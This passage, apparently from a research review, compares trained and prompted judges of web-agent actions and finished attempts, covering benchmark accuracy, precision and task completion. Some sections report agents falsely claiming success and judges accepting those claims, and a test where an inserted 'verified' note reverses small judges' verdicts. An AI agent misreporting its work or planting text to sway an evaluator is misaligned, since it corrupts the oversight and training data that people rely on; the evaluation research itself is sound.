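WebArbiter's average is nine points higher than GPT-5's, but almost all of that lead comes from Mind2Web, the source of WebArbiter's training sites, where it is ahead by 27 points. On WebArena it trails GPT-5 by three points, or six steps. Across the three sources other than Mind2Web, WebArbiter gets about 308 of 443 steps right and GPT-5 about 300. That difference could easily be chance, so on these sources WebArbiter, a trained 7-billion-parameter model, has matched GPT-5 but not clearly beaten it.

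The same is true of a later version of WebArbiter that uses a newer base model, Qwen3-8B. It has the highest average of all, 76.7%, and scores 94.1% on Mind2Web, but it gets about 298 of the other 443 steps right.

The averages weight each source equally, so one AssistantBench step counts as much as 24 Mind2Web steps. If every step counts equally, Web-Shepherd gets 58% right, ahead of GPT-4o at 56% and GPT-4o-mini at 52%. Web-Shepherd's low average therefore comes from sites outside Mind2Web. For a developer whose agent works on such sites, the columns for the other sources are more relevant than either average.

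Prompted judges are much more accurate when they compare actions in pairs than when they rate each action separately. The Mind2Web parts of the two tests contain the same numbers of steps (142, 148 and 417), so they probably use the same pages and correct actions, although the wrong actions may differ. On these steps, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy is 12.9% when it rates actions separately and 50.9% when it compares pairs, while GPT-4o's rises from 31.1% to 52.6%. Both models do slightly better comparing pairs without a checklist than rating actions separately with the reference checklist. So a good part of Web-Shepherd's lead on WebRewardBench comes from having the prompted judges rate actions separately.

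### Why Web-Shepherd's score fell

Web-Shepherd's 8-billion-parameter version gets 95.7% of WebArena steps right in one test and 43.9% in the other. Each team's model comes first on the test that the team built. The difference in Web-Shepherd's scores could come from the steps used in each test, from how Zhang and colleagues ran the model, or from the model itself.

The small size of the original sample explains little of the gap between Web-Shepherd's two scores, because a judge that is right 44% of the time would be extremely unlikely to get 66 out of 69. Harder added steps are not enough to explain the gap either. If all 69 original steps are among the 201 in WebPRMBench and Web-Shepherd still gets 66 of them right, its total of about 88 means it gets only about 22 of the other 132 right. That is 17%, slightly worse than guessing.

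Zhang and colleagues print the prompt they used for WebArbiter but don't describe how they ran Web-Shepherd. They mention no reference checklists, so Web-Shepherd probably wrote its own. The Mind2Web results give some idea of how much their set-up lowered its score. In Kim and colleagues' test, Web-Shepherd scored 84.0% on the Mind2Web steps with reference checklists and 77.4% with its own. Zhang and colleagues measured 73.7%, about ten points below the score with reference checklists, and one would expect the change of checklist to account for most of that gap. On the WebArena steps in WebRewardBench, Web-Shepherd scored only 1.5 points lower with its own checklists than with reference ones.

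The scoring rule could matter more. Web-Shepherd's average step accuracy on WebRewardBench is 86.1% when five answers are scored by their probabilities, and 67.4% when a single answer is scored by its words. If Zhang and colleagues used the single-answer method, that could explain up to about 19 points of the drop, though their Mind2Web figure of 73.7% suggests they used a better one.

Ties probably aren't the explanation either. On WorkArena, the 3-billion-parameter version of Web-Shepherd wins 50.0% of pairs and gets 21.2% of steps right, close to the 50% and 20% expected from ranking the five actions at random without ties. If the test counted many ties as losses, the share of pairs won would normally be below 50%.

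Web-Shepherd handles some unfamiliar websites well. Its training sites all come from the training part of Mind2Web, but 565 of the 707 Mind2Web test steps are on other sites. In Kim and colleagues' test, Web-Shepherd scored 82.4% on the 142 steps from familiar sites, 80.4% on the 148 steps from new sites in familiar categories, and 85.9% on the 417 steps from sites in new categories.

In both the Mind2Web steps and the training data, a person chose the correct action and a language model wrote the thought behind it afterwards. Language-model agents produced the wrong actions and their thoughts, and the two sets share several of these models. Kim and colleagues made their 69 WebArena steps in the same way. Web-Shepherd could therefore score well on all 776 steps partly by recognising which action came from a person. In the rest of WebPRMBench, agents also supplied most of the correct actions,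 so this clue disappears.

This explanation fits the results better than the others, but nobody has tested it directly. A simple test would be to remove the thoughts from every action in WebRewardBench and score Web-Shepherd again. Peng and colleagues removed the thoughts from their training data because of this risk. The other judges' results also fit this explanation. GPT-5 is less accurate on the Mind2Web steps than on the WebArena ones (62.4% and 71.6%), while both trained judges are much more accurate on the Mind2Web steps. WebArbiter had the same training data as Web-Shepherd, and its accuracy is also about 20 points lower on the WebArena steps.

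In Kim and colleagues' live experiments, Web-Shepherd helped agents complete more tasks on WebArena, which would be surprising if its accuracy at ranking actions there were as low as 43.9%. Its real accuracy on those sites is probably between the two figures.

### Training and information

A judge can choose badly because it has learned too little about web tasks or because it lacks information about what each action will do. *Discriminative World Models for Web Agents* makes it possible to separate these causes by testing the same base model as a judge with and without training, and with and without a description of the page each action would lead to. The table gives step accuracy on WebPRMBench, and its middle column averages the three sources outside Mind2Web.

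| Qwen2.5-7B as the judge | Mind2Web | Other three | All four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 39.2% | 44.0% | 42.8% |
| Untrained, with predicted pages | 48.8% | 56.6% | 54.7% |
| Trained | 60.9% | 54.1% | 55.8% |
| Trained, with predicted pages | 89.4% | 67.1% | 72.7% |

On sources other than Mind2Web, predictions raise the judge's accuracy by 13 points and training raises it by 10. Each gain is the same with or without the other, so predictions and training seem to fix different weaknesses. An untrained judge with predictions is slightly more accurate on these sources than a trained judge without them.

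On Mind2Web, predictions help the trained judge more than the untrained one, adding 28 points compared with 10. Training on Mind2Web may teach the judge how to use predictions on similar examples, which would be another sign that Mind2Web scores overstate how well a trained judge works elsewhere.

The quality of the predictions also matters. When the descriptions came from WebWorld-8B, a model trained to write out the whole next page, the trained judge averaged 67.6% instead of 72.7%. WebWorld-8B's descriptions were also longer, averaging 413 tokens compared with 92. Most of a page stays the same after a click, so a full listing can make the one change that matters hard to find.

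The judge can be left untrained, but the model that writes the predictions was trained, so these results don't show that prompting alone is enough. The prediction model learned from 7,730 pages in recorded WebArena attempts where agents had tried several different actions. On pages held back from training, its descriptions let another model pick the real resulting page from two options 80.8% of the time. With descriptions from a prompted GPT-4o, the figure was 49.4%, no better than chance, although GPT-4o's predictions did help the WebDreamer agent.

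The same paper tests the predictions on the 165 tasks of WebArena-Lite, with GPT-4o as both policy and judge:

- With one action proposed at each step and no judge, the agent completed 13.9% of tasks (23).
- With five proposed actions and GPT-4o choosing among them, it completed 21.8% (36).
- With a predicted page for each action as well, it completed 28.5% (47).

A prompted judge with no checklist and no training helped GPT-4o complete 13 more tasks, and predictions helped it complete another 11. On a set this small, the second gain could be partly luck. The prediction model had also learned from recordings of the same WebArena sites, so the experiment doesn't test it on new ones. GPT-4o's success rate without a judge was also low in this experiment. In Kim and colleagues' software, it completed 31.5% of these tasks without a judge, which leaves less room for a judge to help.

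### Newer judges

The newest prompted judge that Zhang and colleagues tested is GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. Prompted models have improved quickly since then. On the three sources outside Mind2Web, Qwen3.5-9B averages 64.0% before Peng and colleagues train it. That is 20 points more than the older Qwen2.5-7B and close to GPT-5's 66.5%. Qwen3.5-9B is an open-weight model that can run on a single GPU, and even untrained it is only about six points behind WebArbiter's 69.6%.

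Fan and colleagues' experiments from November 2026 also include web pages. An agent produced a default action and eight alternatives at each step of Multimodal-Mind2Web, a version of Mind2Web with screenshots. A judge could then replace the default. The table shows the share of steps at which the final action was right for each of three small policies.

| Who chose the action | GUI-R1-3B | GUI-R1-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-3B |
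|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (default action) | 38.0% | 47.8% | 19.3% |
| Majority vote | 42.5% | 49.8% | 20.4% |
| Prompted Qwen3-VL, 8 billion | 46.0% | 49.5% | 28.4% |
| Prompted Qwen3-VL, 235 billion | 41.1% | 49.3% | 23.6% |
| GUI-Critic-R1, trained | 39.3% | 48.5% | 26.6% |
| ICM-r2, trained | 45.3% | 50.3% | 30.8% |
| Jev | 50.8% | 53.5% | 32.5% |

These percentages aren't comparable with WebPRMBench's, because a judge can't pick the right action if the policy never proposed it. The two trained judges learned largely from phone apps, so web pages were new to them. One did worse than the small prompted judge with all three policies, and the other did about as well. This again suggests that training helps mainly on examples like those in the training data.

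The larger prompted judge did no better than the smaller one, perhaps because their scores were produced differently. The small Qwen model's score was the probability it gave to the word "Yes", while the large one wrote a number from 0 to 100. Jev, which came first with every policy, is a commercial model from TypeSafe AI that returns a probability for each possible answer to a question. Fan and colleagues gave it no training and used recorded steps only to choose which of its answers to use and when to override the policy. But TypeSafe AI built it to make decisions, so it isn't quite the general model that "prompted judge" usually means.

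Newer models also struggle with the related problem of finding mistakes after they happen. For *SeekJudge*, Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had people label all 5,634 steps in 278 attempts at computer tasks, some of them on the web. About 500 of the steps were wrong. The best judge, which combined two prompted models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Gemini 3.0 Flash, found 43.0% of the wrong steps, and 48.7% of the steps it flagged were wrong. A trained 9-billion-parameter model that used the same method found 33.1%, and 44.5% of its flags were correct.

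These judges could see the whole attempt, including what happened after each step. A judge that ranks actions for an agent has to decide without that information. However, Wan and colleagues deliberately kept attempts whose outcome was hard to determine, so scores on more typical attempts would probably be higher.

### When more than one action is right

Both tests count exactly one of the five actions as correct, so a judge that prefers an equally good alternative loses the step for no good reason. Even a few valid alternatives among the "wrong" actions can limit scores considerably. Suppose each of the four rejected actions has a probability *q* of being just as good as the labelled one. A judge that always recognises good actions, but chooses at random among them, would have an expected step accuracy of

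[1 − (1 − *q*)⁵] / (5*q*).

This gives 90% for *q* = 5%, 79% for *q* = 12% and 55% for *q* = 30%. Peng and colleagues found that 12% of the "wrong" actions in their own training pairs were valid, as were 30% of those in WebArbiter's. The tests should have fewer, because people checked their rejected actions by hand.

The formula also gives a reason to be suspicious of very high scores. The newer WebArbiter gets 94.1% on Mind2Web. A judge that can't tell which good action the person took could score that high only if *q* were about 3% or less. Either the labels are that clean, or WebArbiter has learned something about which actions people in these recordings tend to take. Learning this would raise its test score without making it more useful to an agent.

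GPT-5 picks the labelled action in 82.1% of pairs, slightly fewer than GPT-4o-mini's 82.6%, but it gets every pair right in many more steps (65.5% compared with 56.9%). Its errors must therefore be concentrated in fewer steps, where it rejects the labelled action several times. It could be misreading those pages or choosing a different route that also works.

Stricter filtering makes the labels more reliable but removes the close choices. Zhang and colleagues kept only rejected actions that were clearly invalid or made no progress, whereas a real policy may propose three reasonable actions and two that are subtly wrong. They also used the shortest route as the standard, which is a problem because an agent that doesn't know a site sometimes has to look around. Opening a menu to see what it contains is sensible even if an expert would have skipped it.

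*AgentProcessBench* (2026) scores each step +1 if it helps, −1 if it does harm, and 0 if it is reasonable but neutral or exploratory. These labels still depend on annotators' opinions, and the benchmark covers agents that use text-based tools rather than web pages.

*Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2026) presents WebStep, a benchmark that doesn't rely on a single demonstrated route. It has ten purpose-built websites, each controlled by an explicit model of the site's state. A program can track how an agent's actions change that state and measure exploration and execution separately, along with how much of the necessary information the agent has found. The method works only on sites built for it, but on those sites it could label an unusual action by its effects, even if no person had ever taken that action.

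## Accuracy at judging finished attempts

A judge has much more evidence after an agent has finished than in the middle of a task. It can look at all the pages, the actions and the final answer, and it no longer has to predict what a click will do. For example, if the agent had to post a review, the last page may show the review.

Judging a finished attempt also takes only one answer, while Web-Shepherd generates 250 over a ten-step task, so a developer can afford a much more expensive judge. Even if reading a whole attempt took four times as many tokens as reading one page, a judge that cost 50 times as much per token would still cost less overall.

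Finished attempts are difficult to judge. A long attempt can contain over a hundred screenshots, and an attempt fails if it misses even one of the task's conditions. The agent's own account of what it did may also be wrong.

### Why precision matters most for training data

Suppose an agent makes 100 attempts and 30 succeed. Two judges mark them as follows.

| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Successes approved (of 30) | 24 | 15 |
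| Failures approved (of 70) | 10 | 2 |
| Correct verdicts (of 100) | 84 | 83 |
| Precision | 71% | 88% |
| Recall | 80% | 50% |

The judges are almost equally accurate, but they would produce very different training data. If a developer trained an agent on the attempts each judge approved, 10 of judge A's 34 examples would teach the agent to do the task wrongly, compared with 2 of judge B's 17.

Judge B finds fewer good examples, but the developer can make up for that by running more attempts. With 160 attempts instead of 100, judge B would approve about 24 good ones and three bad ones. Running more attempts with judge A just adds bad examples at the same rate. (Low recall is more harmful if the judge always rejects the same kind of success, because the agent then never learns from it.)

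Precision also depends on how often the agent succeeds. If a share *s* of attempts succeed, and the judge approves a share *R* of the successes and *F* of the failures, then

precision = *sR* / (*sR* + (1 − *s*)*F*).

Judge A has a recall (*R*) of 0.80 and a false positive rate (*F*) of 0.14. On harder tasks where only 10% of attempts succeed, its precision would fall from 71% to 38%. Precision figures from test sets with different success rates are therefore not directly comparable.

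### Expert labels and official checks

*AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) tests judges of finished web attempts. It contains 1,302 attempts at 351 tasks by agents based on GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3.3 and Qwen2.5-VL. The tasks came from WebArena, VisualWebArena, AssistantBench, WorkArena and its harder successor, WorkArena++. Six experts who research web agents recorded whether each attempt succeeded, whether it had unwanted side effects, and whether the agent got stuck repeating itself. When a second expert marked one agent's WebArena attempts, the two experts agreed on success for 89.3% of them.

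None of the 12 prompted judges tested reached 70% precision. The best, with a precision of 69.8% and a recall of 83.1%, was GPT-4o when it read the agent's actions and reasoning along with the accessibility tree of the last page. More information didn't necessarily help. GPT-4o-mini had a precision of 64.5% with the last screenshot, 61.5% with the accessibility tree and 62.1% with both.

Judges often accepted the agent's account of events. One agent had to open the product in the second row and second column of a page. It opened the second product in the first row and wrote that this was the right one, and the judge agreed. Another agent had to buy the cheapest cereal with a cartoon character on the box. The agent found the cereal but didn't buy it, and the judge wrote that the agent had bought it.

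The test sets' official rule-based checks had a higher precision of 83.8%, but their recall was 55.9%, so they missed almost half of the successes. In one WebArena task, an agent had to find the national park closest to the largest city in Maine. The agent gave the right park in a full sentence, but the check rejected the answer because it was not exactly "Acadia National Park".

These errors change both the scores and the ranking of agents. According to the experts, the GPT-4o agent completed 42.3% of the WebArena tasks and the Qwen agent 33.3%. The official checks gave them 25.6% and 29.5%, which put Qwen ahead.

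Better rules can fix some of this. *Let's Think in Two Steps* (Andrade, Cha and colleagues, 2025) corrected bugs, wrong answers and mismatched requirements in VisualWebArena's checks. The revised checks agreed almost perfectly with human labels on a separate set of attempts.

### WebJudge

A judge that sees only the last screenshot can miss important earlier steps, while one that sees every screenshot may have too much to read. *An Illusion of Progress?* proposes a compromise called WebJudge, which works in three stages:

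1. **Key points:** a prompted model lists what the task requires, such as a restaurant's location and minimum rating.
2. **Key screenshots:** a model describes each screenshot and scores its relevance from 1 to 5. WebJudge keeps only those that score above a set threshold.
3. **Verdict:** a prompted model reads the task, the key points, the remaining screenshots and the list of actions, and decides whether the agent succeeded.

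WebJudge ignores the agent's reasoning and final answer, so false claims in them can't affect its verdict. However, it could therefore approve an attempt in which the agent found the right page but reported the wrong answer.

The precision figures given earlier for this method (73.7% with GPT-4o, 75.7% with a 7-billion-parameter model and 82.0% with o4-mini) come from AgentRewardBench. The 7-billion-parameter model is trained, but it only describes and scores the screenshots, which is the method's second stage. A prompted model such as GPT-4o or o4-mini still lists the key points and gives the verdict, so the figures don't compare a trained judge with prompted ones.

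WebJudge's smaller model was trained on screenshot descriptions and scores from GPT-4o, GPT-4.1-mini, Claude 3.7 and Qwen2.5-VL-72B. Its main benefit is lower cost, since judging an attempt with 100 screenshots takes two calls to a large model instead of the usual 102.

Readers can also use the published success rates to work out how many attempts each version approved on WebArena, VisualWebArena and WorkArena++. These sets contain about 930 of the test attempts, and the experts judged 250 of them successful.

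| Judge | Approved | Of these, successful | Precision | Recall | Wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official checks | 159 | 130 | 82% | 52% | 149 |
| GPT-4o with a simple prompt | 305 | 203 | 67% | 81% | 149 |
| WebJudge with GPT-4o | 253 | 182 | 72% | 73% | 139 |
| WebJudge with the trained model | 200 | 146 | 73% | 58% | 158 |
| WebJudge with o4-mini | 150 | 119 | 79% | 48% | 162 |

WebJudge with o4-mini gave more wrong verdicts than any other evaluator. Its precision is high because it approves few attempts, which makes it useful for filtering training data but bad at measuring how often an agent succeeds. Its verdicts would give a success rate of about 16% instead of 27%. On WorkArena++, it approved only 10 attempts and missed 43 of the 52 successes.

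WebJudge had about the same precision with the trained model as with GPT-4o but missed more successes. On these attempts, training made WebJudge cheaper but not more accurate.

The trained model did better on the 300 live-website tasks of Online-Mind2Web. Across six agents, WebJudge's verdicts matched human verdicts 83.6% of the time when it used GPT-4o, 85.7% with o4-mini and 87.0% with the trained model. For the three agents whose attempts were not in the training data, the trained model matched human verdicts 86.0% of the time and o4-mini 84.1%. But all six agents did the same 300 tasks, so the three-agent comparison tests the trained model on new behaviour and probably not on new tasks.

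### Fast decision models

Subramanian (2026), in *To Jev or Not to Jev*, tested Jev and 13 similar decision models on part of AgentRewardBench. Decision models return only probabilities, not text, which makes them fast and cheap to run.

The test used 292 attempts, of which 92 succeeded. The judges read the task, the actions, shortened versions of the agent's reasoning and the accessibility tree of the last page, but saw no screenshots. The ordinary language models gave verdicts and probabilities without explanations.

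The table includes two summary measures. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is high only if both are. AUROC is the probability that a judge gives a randomly chosen successful attempt a higher score than a randomly chosen failed one. Unlike the other measures, it doesn't depend on the score required for approval.

| Judge | Precision | Recall | F1 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
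| Kev-4B (decision model) | 65.3% | 88.0% | 75.0% | 0.887 |
| pplx-decider 1.2 (decision model) | 77.4% | 70.7% | 73.9% | 0.921 |
| Jev 1.14 (decision model) | 87.5% | 53.3% | 66.2% | 0.895 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 88.9% | 34.8% | 50.0% | 0.874 |
| GPT-5.6, no reasoning | 77.3% | 63.0% | 69.5% | 0.907 |
| GPT-5.6, with reasoning | 81.1% | 65.2% | 72.3% | 0.918 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, with reasoning | 89.3% | 54.3% | 67.6% | 0.933 |

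Kev-4B had the highest F1 and recall, but its precision was fairly low, with failures making up 43 of the 124 attempts it approved. Raising its approval threshold until precision reached 81.8% cut its recall to 29.3%, less than half that of GPT-5.6 with reasoning at similar precision. So Kev-4B's high F1 comes from its lenient threshold, not from being better at telling successes from failures.

Still, Kev-4B's AUROC was statistically indistinguishable from that of Haiku 5.5 and that of GPT-5.6 without reasoning. Its developer trained it on public classification datasets, made-up policies and rules, consumer complaints and data from software tools, but not on web tasks. A small model can apparently learn to judge web attempts reasonably well from training on general decision tasks. The larger pplx-decider had a higher AUROC, close to that of GPT-5.6 with reasoning.

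Subramanian measured cost and speed on text comparisons, which are usually shorter than web attempts. A thousand judgements cost $0.04 to $0.09 with Kev-4B, $0.07 to $0.29 with Haiku, $1.80 to $6.76 with GPT-5.6 using reasoning, and $4.19 to $14.76 with Opus. Kev-4B took a median of 0.7 seconds on a laptop, while the ordinary models had medians of 1.0 to 2.7 seconds over the internet. The laptop was also running other jobs, so the times are only roughly comparable.

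Using Opus 5.5 to judge 812 web attempts, one for each WebArena task, would cost about $16 in input tokens, plus the cost of its reasoning, assuming 5,000 tokens per attempt and the list price of $4 per million input tokens. That is a small price for better training data, although a lab that judges millions of attempts might reasonably find the total too high.

Small judges can also be easier to fool. Subramanian took wrong answers to ordinary text questions and added a note saying someone had verified them. The note reversed 32% of Kev-4B's correct verdicts and 23% of Jev's, compared with 0.4% for Opus. Decision models varied a lot, and the note reversed only 4.7% of pplx-decider's verdicts. A web agent's record can contain similar false claims, as in the attempts where an agent said it had opened the right product.

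All the judges were poor at detecting side effects, such as an unwanted change to a record. The ordinary models had F1 scores of 27% to 34% on this question, and Kev-4B never reported a side effect.

### Agreement bias

Multimodal models often approve failed attempts, a tendency that Andrade and colleagues call agreement bias. They tested models as judges on about 1,300 attempts from VisualWebArena and OSWorld, and found that the models tended to write explanations that made a bad attempt look reasonable. For example, if an agent was told to buy the cheapest product but bought the first search result without comparing prices, a judge might still approve the attempt.

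Asking the same model several times and taking the majority answer barely helps it catch failures. On failed VisualWebArena attempts, a typical judge's answer was right only 48% of the time, so the wrong answer often won the vote. Voting raised the share of failures that one judge caught from 47% to 48%. Allowing only "success" or "failure" as answers, without "partial success", lowered the share caught from 47% to 36%.

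A proposed remedy, self-grounded verification, needs no training. The model first sees only the task and the opening screenshot, and describes what a good attempt should involve. It then judges the full attempt with this description in the prompt. Because it writes the description before seeing what the agent did, it can't adjust its standards to fit the attempt.

| Judge | Failures caught, before | After | Successes recognised, before | After |
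|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 40% | 65% | 96% | 92% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 55% | 76% | 94% | 88% |
| GPT-4.1 | 64% | 78% | 90% | 87% |
| GPT-5 | 78% | 87% | 86% | 85% |

The extra step helped every model and caught more VisualWebArena failures than instructions with human-written criteria (71% compared with 53%). For the earlier example with 30 successes in 100 attempts, GPT-5's figures imply that precision rose from 63% to 74%. Some of the successes the judge no longer accepted were debatable. For example, the official checks passed agents that bought the first product they saw if it was the cheapest, but the stricter judge rejected them for not checking that it was.

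Newer models may be less prone to this bias. In Subramanian's test, GPT-5.6 with reasoning approved only 7% of the failures and Opus 5.5 only 3%. Those attempts came from older agents, though, and Andrade and colleagues found that the bias was worse with stronger agents. The newer judges also read only text. So it's unclear how much of the improvement comes from the models themselves.

Another remedy is to improve the judge's instructions automatically. In *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation*, Quinn, Dylan and colleagues (2026) start with attempts whose true outcomes they know. A model repeatedly rewrites the judging criteria based on the judge's errors, and the program keeps the version that agrees best with the known outcomes on a separate set of attempts. The judge's weights stay the same, and people can read and edit the final criteria.

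On customer-service tasks, the learned criteria lowered the share of failed attempts that a 7-billion-parameter judge approved from 17.3% to 11.5%. That is a reduction of about a third, or three attempts, although the paper describes it as roughly half. The overall gain in agreement was not statistically significant. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, the learned criteria produced slightly better rankings of attempts than ordinary instructions did, but slightly less accurate scores. The method avoids training a model but still requires collecting labelled attempts.

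### Newer judges on phones

The largest recent comparison of judges covers phone apps, so its results may not carry over fully to websites. In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) collected 931 attempts in 59 Android apps and had people label them. They then tested six prompting methods with five models, including GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3 Flash.

Accuracy ranged from 76.4% to 90.9%. Gemini 3 Flash achieved the best result with a simple prompt, up to 48 screenshots, and no accessibility tree. GPT-5-mini reached 90.8% with the same prompt. For comparison, two human annotators agreed 88.4% of the time before discussing their differences.

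The precision figures are much higher than those from AgentRewardBench, partly because 53% of the phone attempts succeeded. GPT-5-mini had a precision of 88.3% and a recall of 95.1%, so it approved about 14% of the failures. If only 30% of the attempts had succeeded, the same error rates would give a precision of about 74%. GPT-4o approved about 15% of failures in the reconstructed AgentRewardBench counts, so the improvement since then may be mostly in recognising successes.

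Wang and colleagues also tested WebJudge. With GPT-5-mini, it reached 87.6% accuracy and used 20 times as many tokens as the simple prompt. However, its precision was higher, at 92.2%, so it might still be the better filter for training data.

WebJudge's trained 7-billion-parameter model reached 76.3% accuracy, below all 30 prompted combinations. Its published accuracy and precision imply that it approved about 42% of failed attempts. The test may be unfair, because the developers trained the model on websites and only to select screenshots, while Wang and colleagues treat it as a complete judge. But the result suggests that a model trained for one part of web judging won't necessarily work as a general judge of finished attempts.

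Models also differed in the kind of mistake they made most often. Wang and colleagues looked at attempts that at least four of five judging methods got wrong. With GPT-5-mini, 30 of the 48 errors were successful attempts that the judge rejected, often because it relied too much on the last screenshot. With Qwen2.5-VL-72B, 71 of the 78 errors were failed attempts that the judge approved, often because it overlooked a condition such as finding the *nearest* car park.

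Voting among judges that use different methods can work, unlike voting among repeated answers to the same prompt. When at least three of the six methods had to approve an attempt, GPT-5-mini had a precision of 90.0% and a recall of 93.3%. Requiring five approvals raised precision to 95.1% but lowered recall to 67.4%. The stricter rule needs no training, and its precision would still be about 88% if 30 of 100 attempts were successful.

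## Effects on completed tasks

A judge that ranks actions well on a benchmark won't necessarily help an agent finish more tasks. It can only choose among the actions that the policy proposes, so it can't help if they are all bad or all the same. The agent may also recover from a bad click without the judge. The direct test is to run the same agent with and without a judge and compare how many tasks it completes.

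### Web-Shepherd on WebArena-Lite

Kim and colleagues ran this test on WebArena-Lite. As in the original tree search, the program took 20 outputs from the policy at each step and kept the five most frequent actions. The judge then picked one of the five, and the test set's own check determined whether the agent had succeeded. The table gives success rates, with the number of completed tasks in brackets.

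| Judge | GPT-4o-mini as policy | GPT-4o as policy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.6% (39) | 31.5% (52) |
| GPT-4o-mini, no checklist | 15.8% (26) | – |
| GPT-4o-mini, with checklist | 24.2% (40) | 26.7% (44) |
| Web-Shepherd, 3 billion | 32.1% (53) | 37.0% (61) |
| Web-Shepherd, 8 billion | 34.5% (57) | 39.4% (65) |

The trained judge's gain over GPT-4o-mini with a checklist is 10.3 points, or 17 tasks. The abstract gives the gain over GPT-4o-mini as 10.9 points, but that is the gain over having no judge. The 10.3-point gain is the better measure of what the trained judge contributes, because both agents with a judge chose from 20 outputs at each step. The agent without a judge presumably generated only one, and generating more can change the success rate by itself.

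With 165 tasks, each success rate has a standard error of three to four points, and the difference between two rates has a standard error of about five. Web-Shepherd's lead over the prompted judge is therefore about two standard errors with GPT-4o-mini as the policy, and two and a half with GPT-4o. The prompted judge cost GPT-4o eight tasks, but that is only about one standard error and could easily be chance. (These estimates treat the runs as independent. Every agent attempted the same tasks, so the real uncertainty is probably a little smaller.)

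Across both policies, agents completed 91 of 330 attempts without a judge, 84 with prompted GPT-4o-mini and its checklist, and 122 with the larger Web-Shepherd. This is fairly good evidence that Web-Shepherd helps, but there is no sign that GPT-4o-mini does.

GPT-4o-mini without a checklist seems to have hurt performance, since the agent completed 13 fewer tasks than it did with no judge. The scoring method may explain why. The judge's scores don't account for how often the policy proposed each action. If 19 of the 20 outputs are the same sensible click and the other is a mistake, a small scoring error is enough for the mistake to be chosen. A judge that gave every action the same score would do less harm, because the program breaks ties in favour of the policy's most frequent choice.

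Web-Shepherd's gain in completed tasks is much smaller than its lead over GPT-4o-mini on WebRewardBench. On the WebArena steps of WebPRMBench, GPT-4o-mini scored higher than Web-Shepherd. Neither benchmark predicts well how many more tasks an agent will finish.

### WebArbiter's results

Zhang and colleagues repeated the experiment with WebArbiter and reported success rates of 40.5% with GPT-4o-mini as the policy and 47.0% with GPT-4o. They also ran GPT-4o-mini as a prompted judge, and this time it raised GPT-4o's success rate by 1.1 points.

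These percentages are averages of the success rates on five sites, so a site with 19 tasks counts as much as one with 45. The rates for each site also show that the agents attempted only 155 tasks, while the results for Web-Shepherd and for no judge, which Zhang and colleagues copied from the earlier paper, come from all 165. *WebOperator* uses a 155-task version of WebArena-Lite with matching task counts for each site, so the smaller set is probably a standard variant. Zhang and colleagues don't explain the difference, even in their appendix. The table converts the results to numbers of completed tasks.

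| Judge | GPT-4o-mini as policy | GPT-4o as policy |
|---|---|---|
| None (copied) | 39 of 165 (23.6%) | 52 of 165 (31.5%) |
| Web-Shepherd, 8 billion (copied) | 57 of 165 (34.5%) | 65 of 165 (39.4%) |
| GPT-4o-mini | 38 of 155 (24.5%) | 50 of 155 (32.3%) |
| WebArbiter, 7 billion | 63 of 155 (40.6%) | 72 of 155 (46.5%) |

The ten missing tasks can't explain all of WebArbiter's lead over Web-Shepherd. Even if WebArbiter had failed all ten, it would have completed six more tasks than Web-Shepherd with one policy and seven more with the other. However, its lead is only slightly more than one standard error in each case, and the two teams may have set up their agents differently.

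WebArbiter's lead over the prompted GPT-4o-mini judge is more reliable, because Zhang and colleagues ran both judges themselves on the same tasks. With WebArbiter as the judge, the agent completed 25 more tasks when its policy was GPT-4o-mini and 22 more when it was GPT-4o. These leads, about 3.1 and 2.6 standard errors, are the strongest evidence so far that a trained judge can help an agent finish more tasks than a small prompted judge can.

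The gain from adding a judge is less certain, because an agent's success rate without one depends heavily on the software around the model. In *WebOperator*, a plain GPT-4o agent with no judge completed 74 of 155 tasks, two more than GPT-4o completed with WebArbiter as the judge. In *Discriminative World Models for Web Agents*, GPT-4o completed only 13.9% of WebArena-Lite without a judge. The two no-judge results for the same policy differ by 34 points, about twice the largest gain from any judge in these experiments.

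The judges' effects also varied by site. With GPT-4o as the policy, the agent completed 18 of 32 GitLab tasks without a judge, 15 with Web-Shepherd and 13 with the prompted judge. With WebArbiter it completed 17 of 30, about the same rate as without a judge. On map tasks, by contrast, Web-Shepherd raised the total from 6 to 11 of 31, and the agent completed 10 of 26 with WebArbiter.

Zhang and colleagues argue that checklists work poorly on GitLab because there are alternative routes to completing a task, and that success on map tasks depends on a precisely worded search, which WebArbiter compares with the instruction. Both explanations are plausible, but the numbers are too small to confirm them.

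### Whether the prompt format matters

With GPT-4o-mini as its evaluator, GPT-4o completed fewer tasks in one experiment and slightly more in the other, possibly because the two teams prompted the evaluator differently. Kim and colleagues had it score one action at a time against a checklist. Zhang and colleagues presumably had it compare actions in pairs, as they did on WebPRMBench. Prompted evaluators were much more accurate on benchmarks when they compared pairs, so they would probably be more useful to an agent that way too.

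The live results are weak evidence for this. GPT-4o's success rate with the prompted judge was 26.7% in one experiment and 32.3% in the other, but the two experiments used different sets of tasks, and the difference is about one standard error. With GPT-4o-mini as the policy, the two formats gave almost identical results (24.2% and 24.5%).

The checklist provides better evidence that prompts matter. Adding one to GPT-4o-mini's prompt, along with the matching scoring method, helped the agent complete 14 more tasks, a gain of about two standard errors. Replacing the prompted judge with Web-Shepherd added another 17 tasks. So changing the prompt helped nearly as much as switching to a trained model, although most of the gain from the new prompt came from undoing the harm caused by a bad one.

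### The missing comparison

GPT-4o-mini is the only prompted judge in either experiment, and beating such a small model doesn't show that a trained judge is better than prompted judges in general. Testing that would require using a strong prompted model such as GPT-5 as the judge, with the same policy, tasks and proposed actions.

GPT-5 might match WebArbiter on completed tasks, since it was about as accurate on the WebArena steps of WebPRMBench. Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-5 on these recorded steps but not as a judge for a live agent. If it did match WebArbiter, the remaining reasons to train a judge would be its cost, speed and the control that comes with running it privately.

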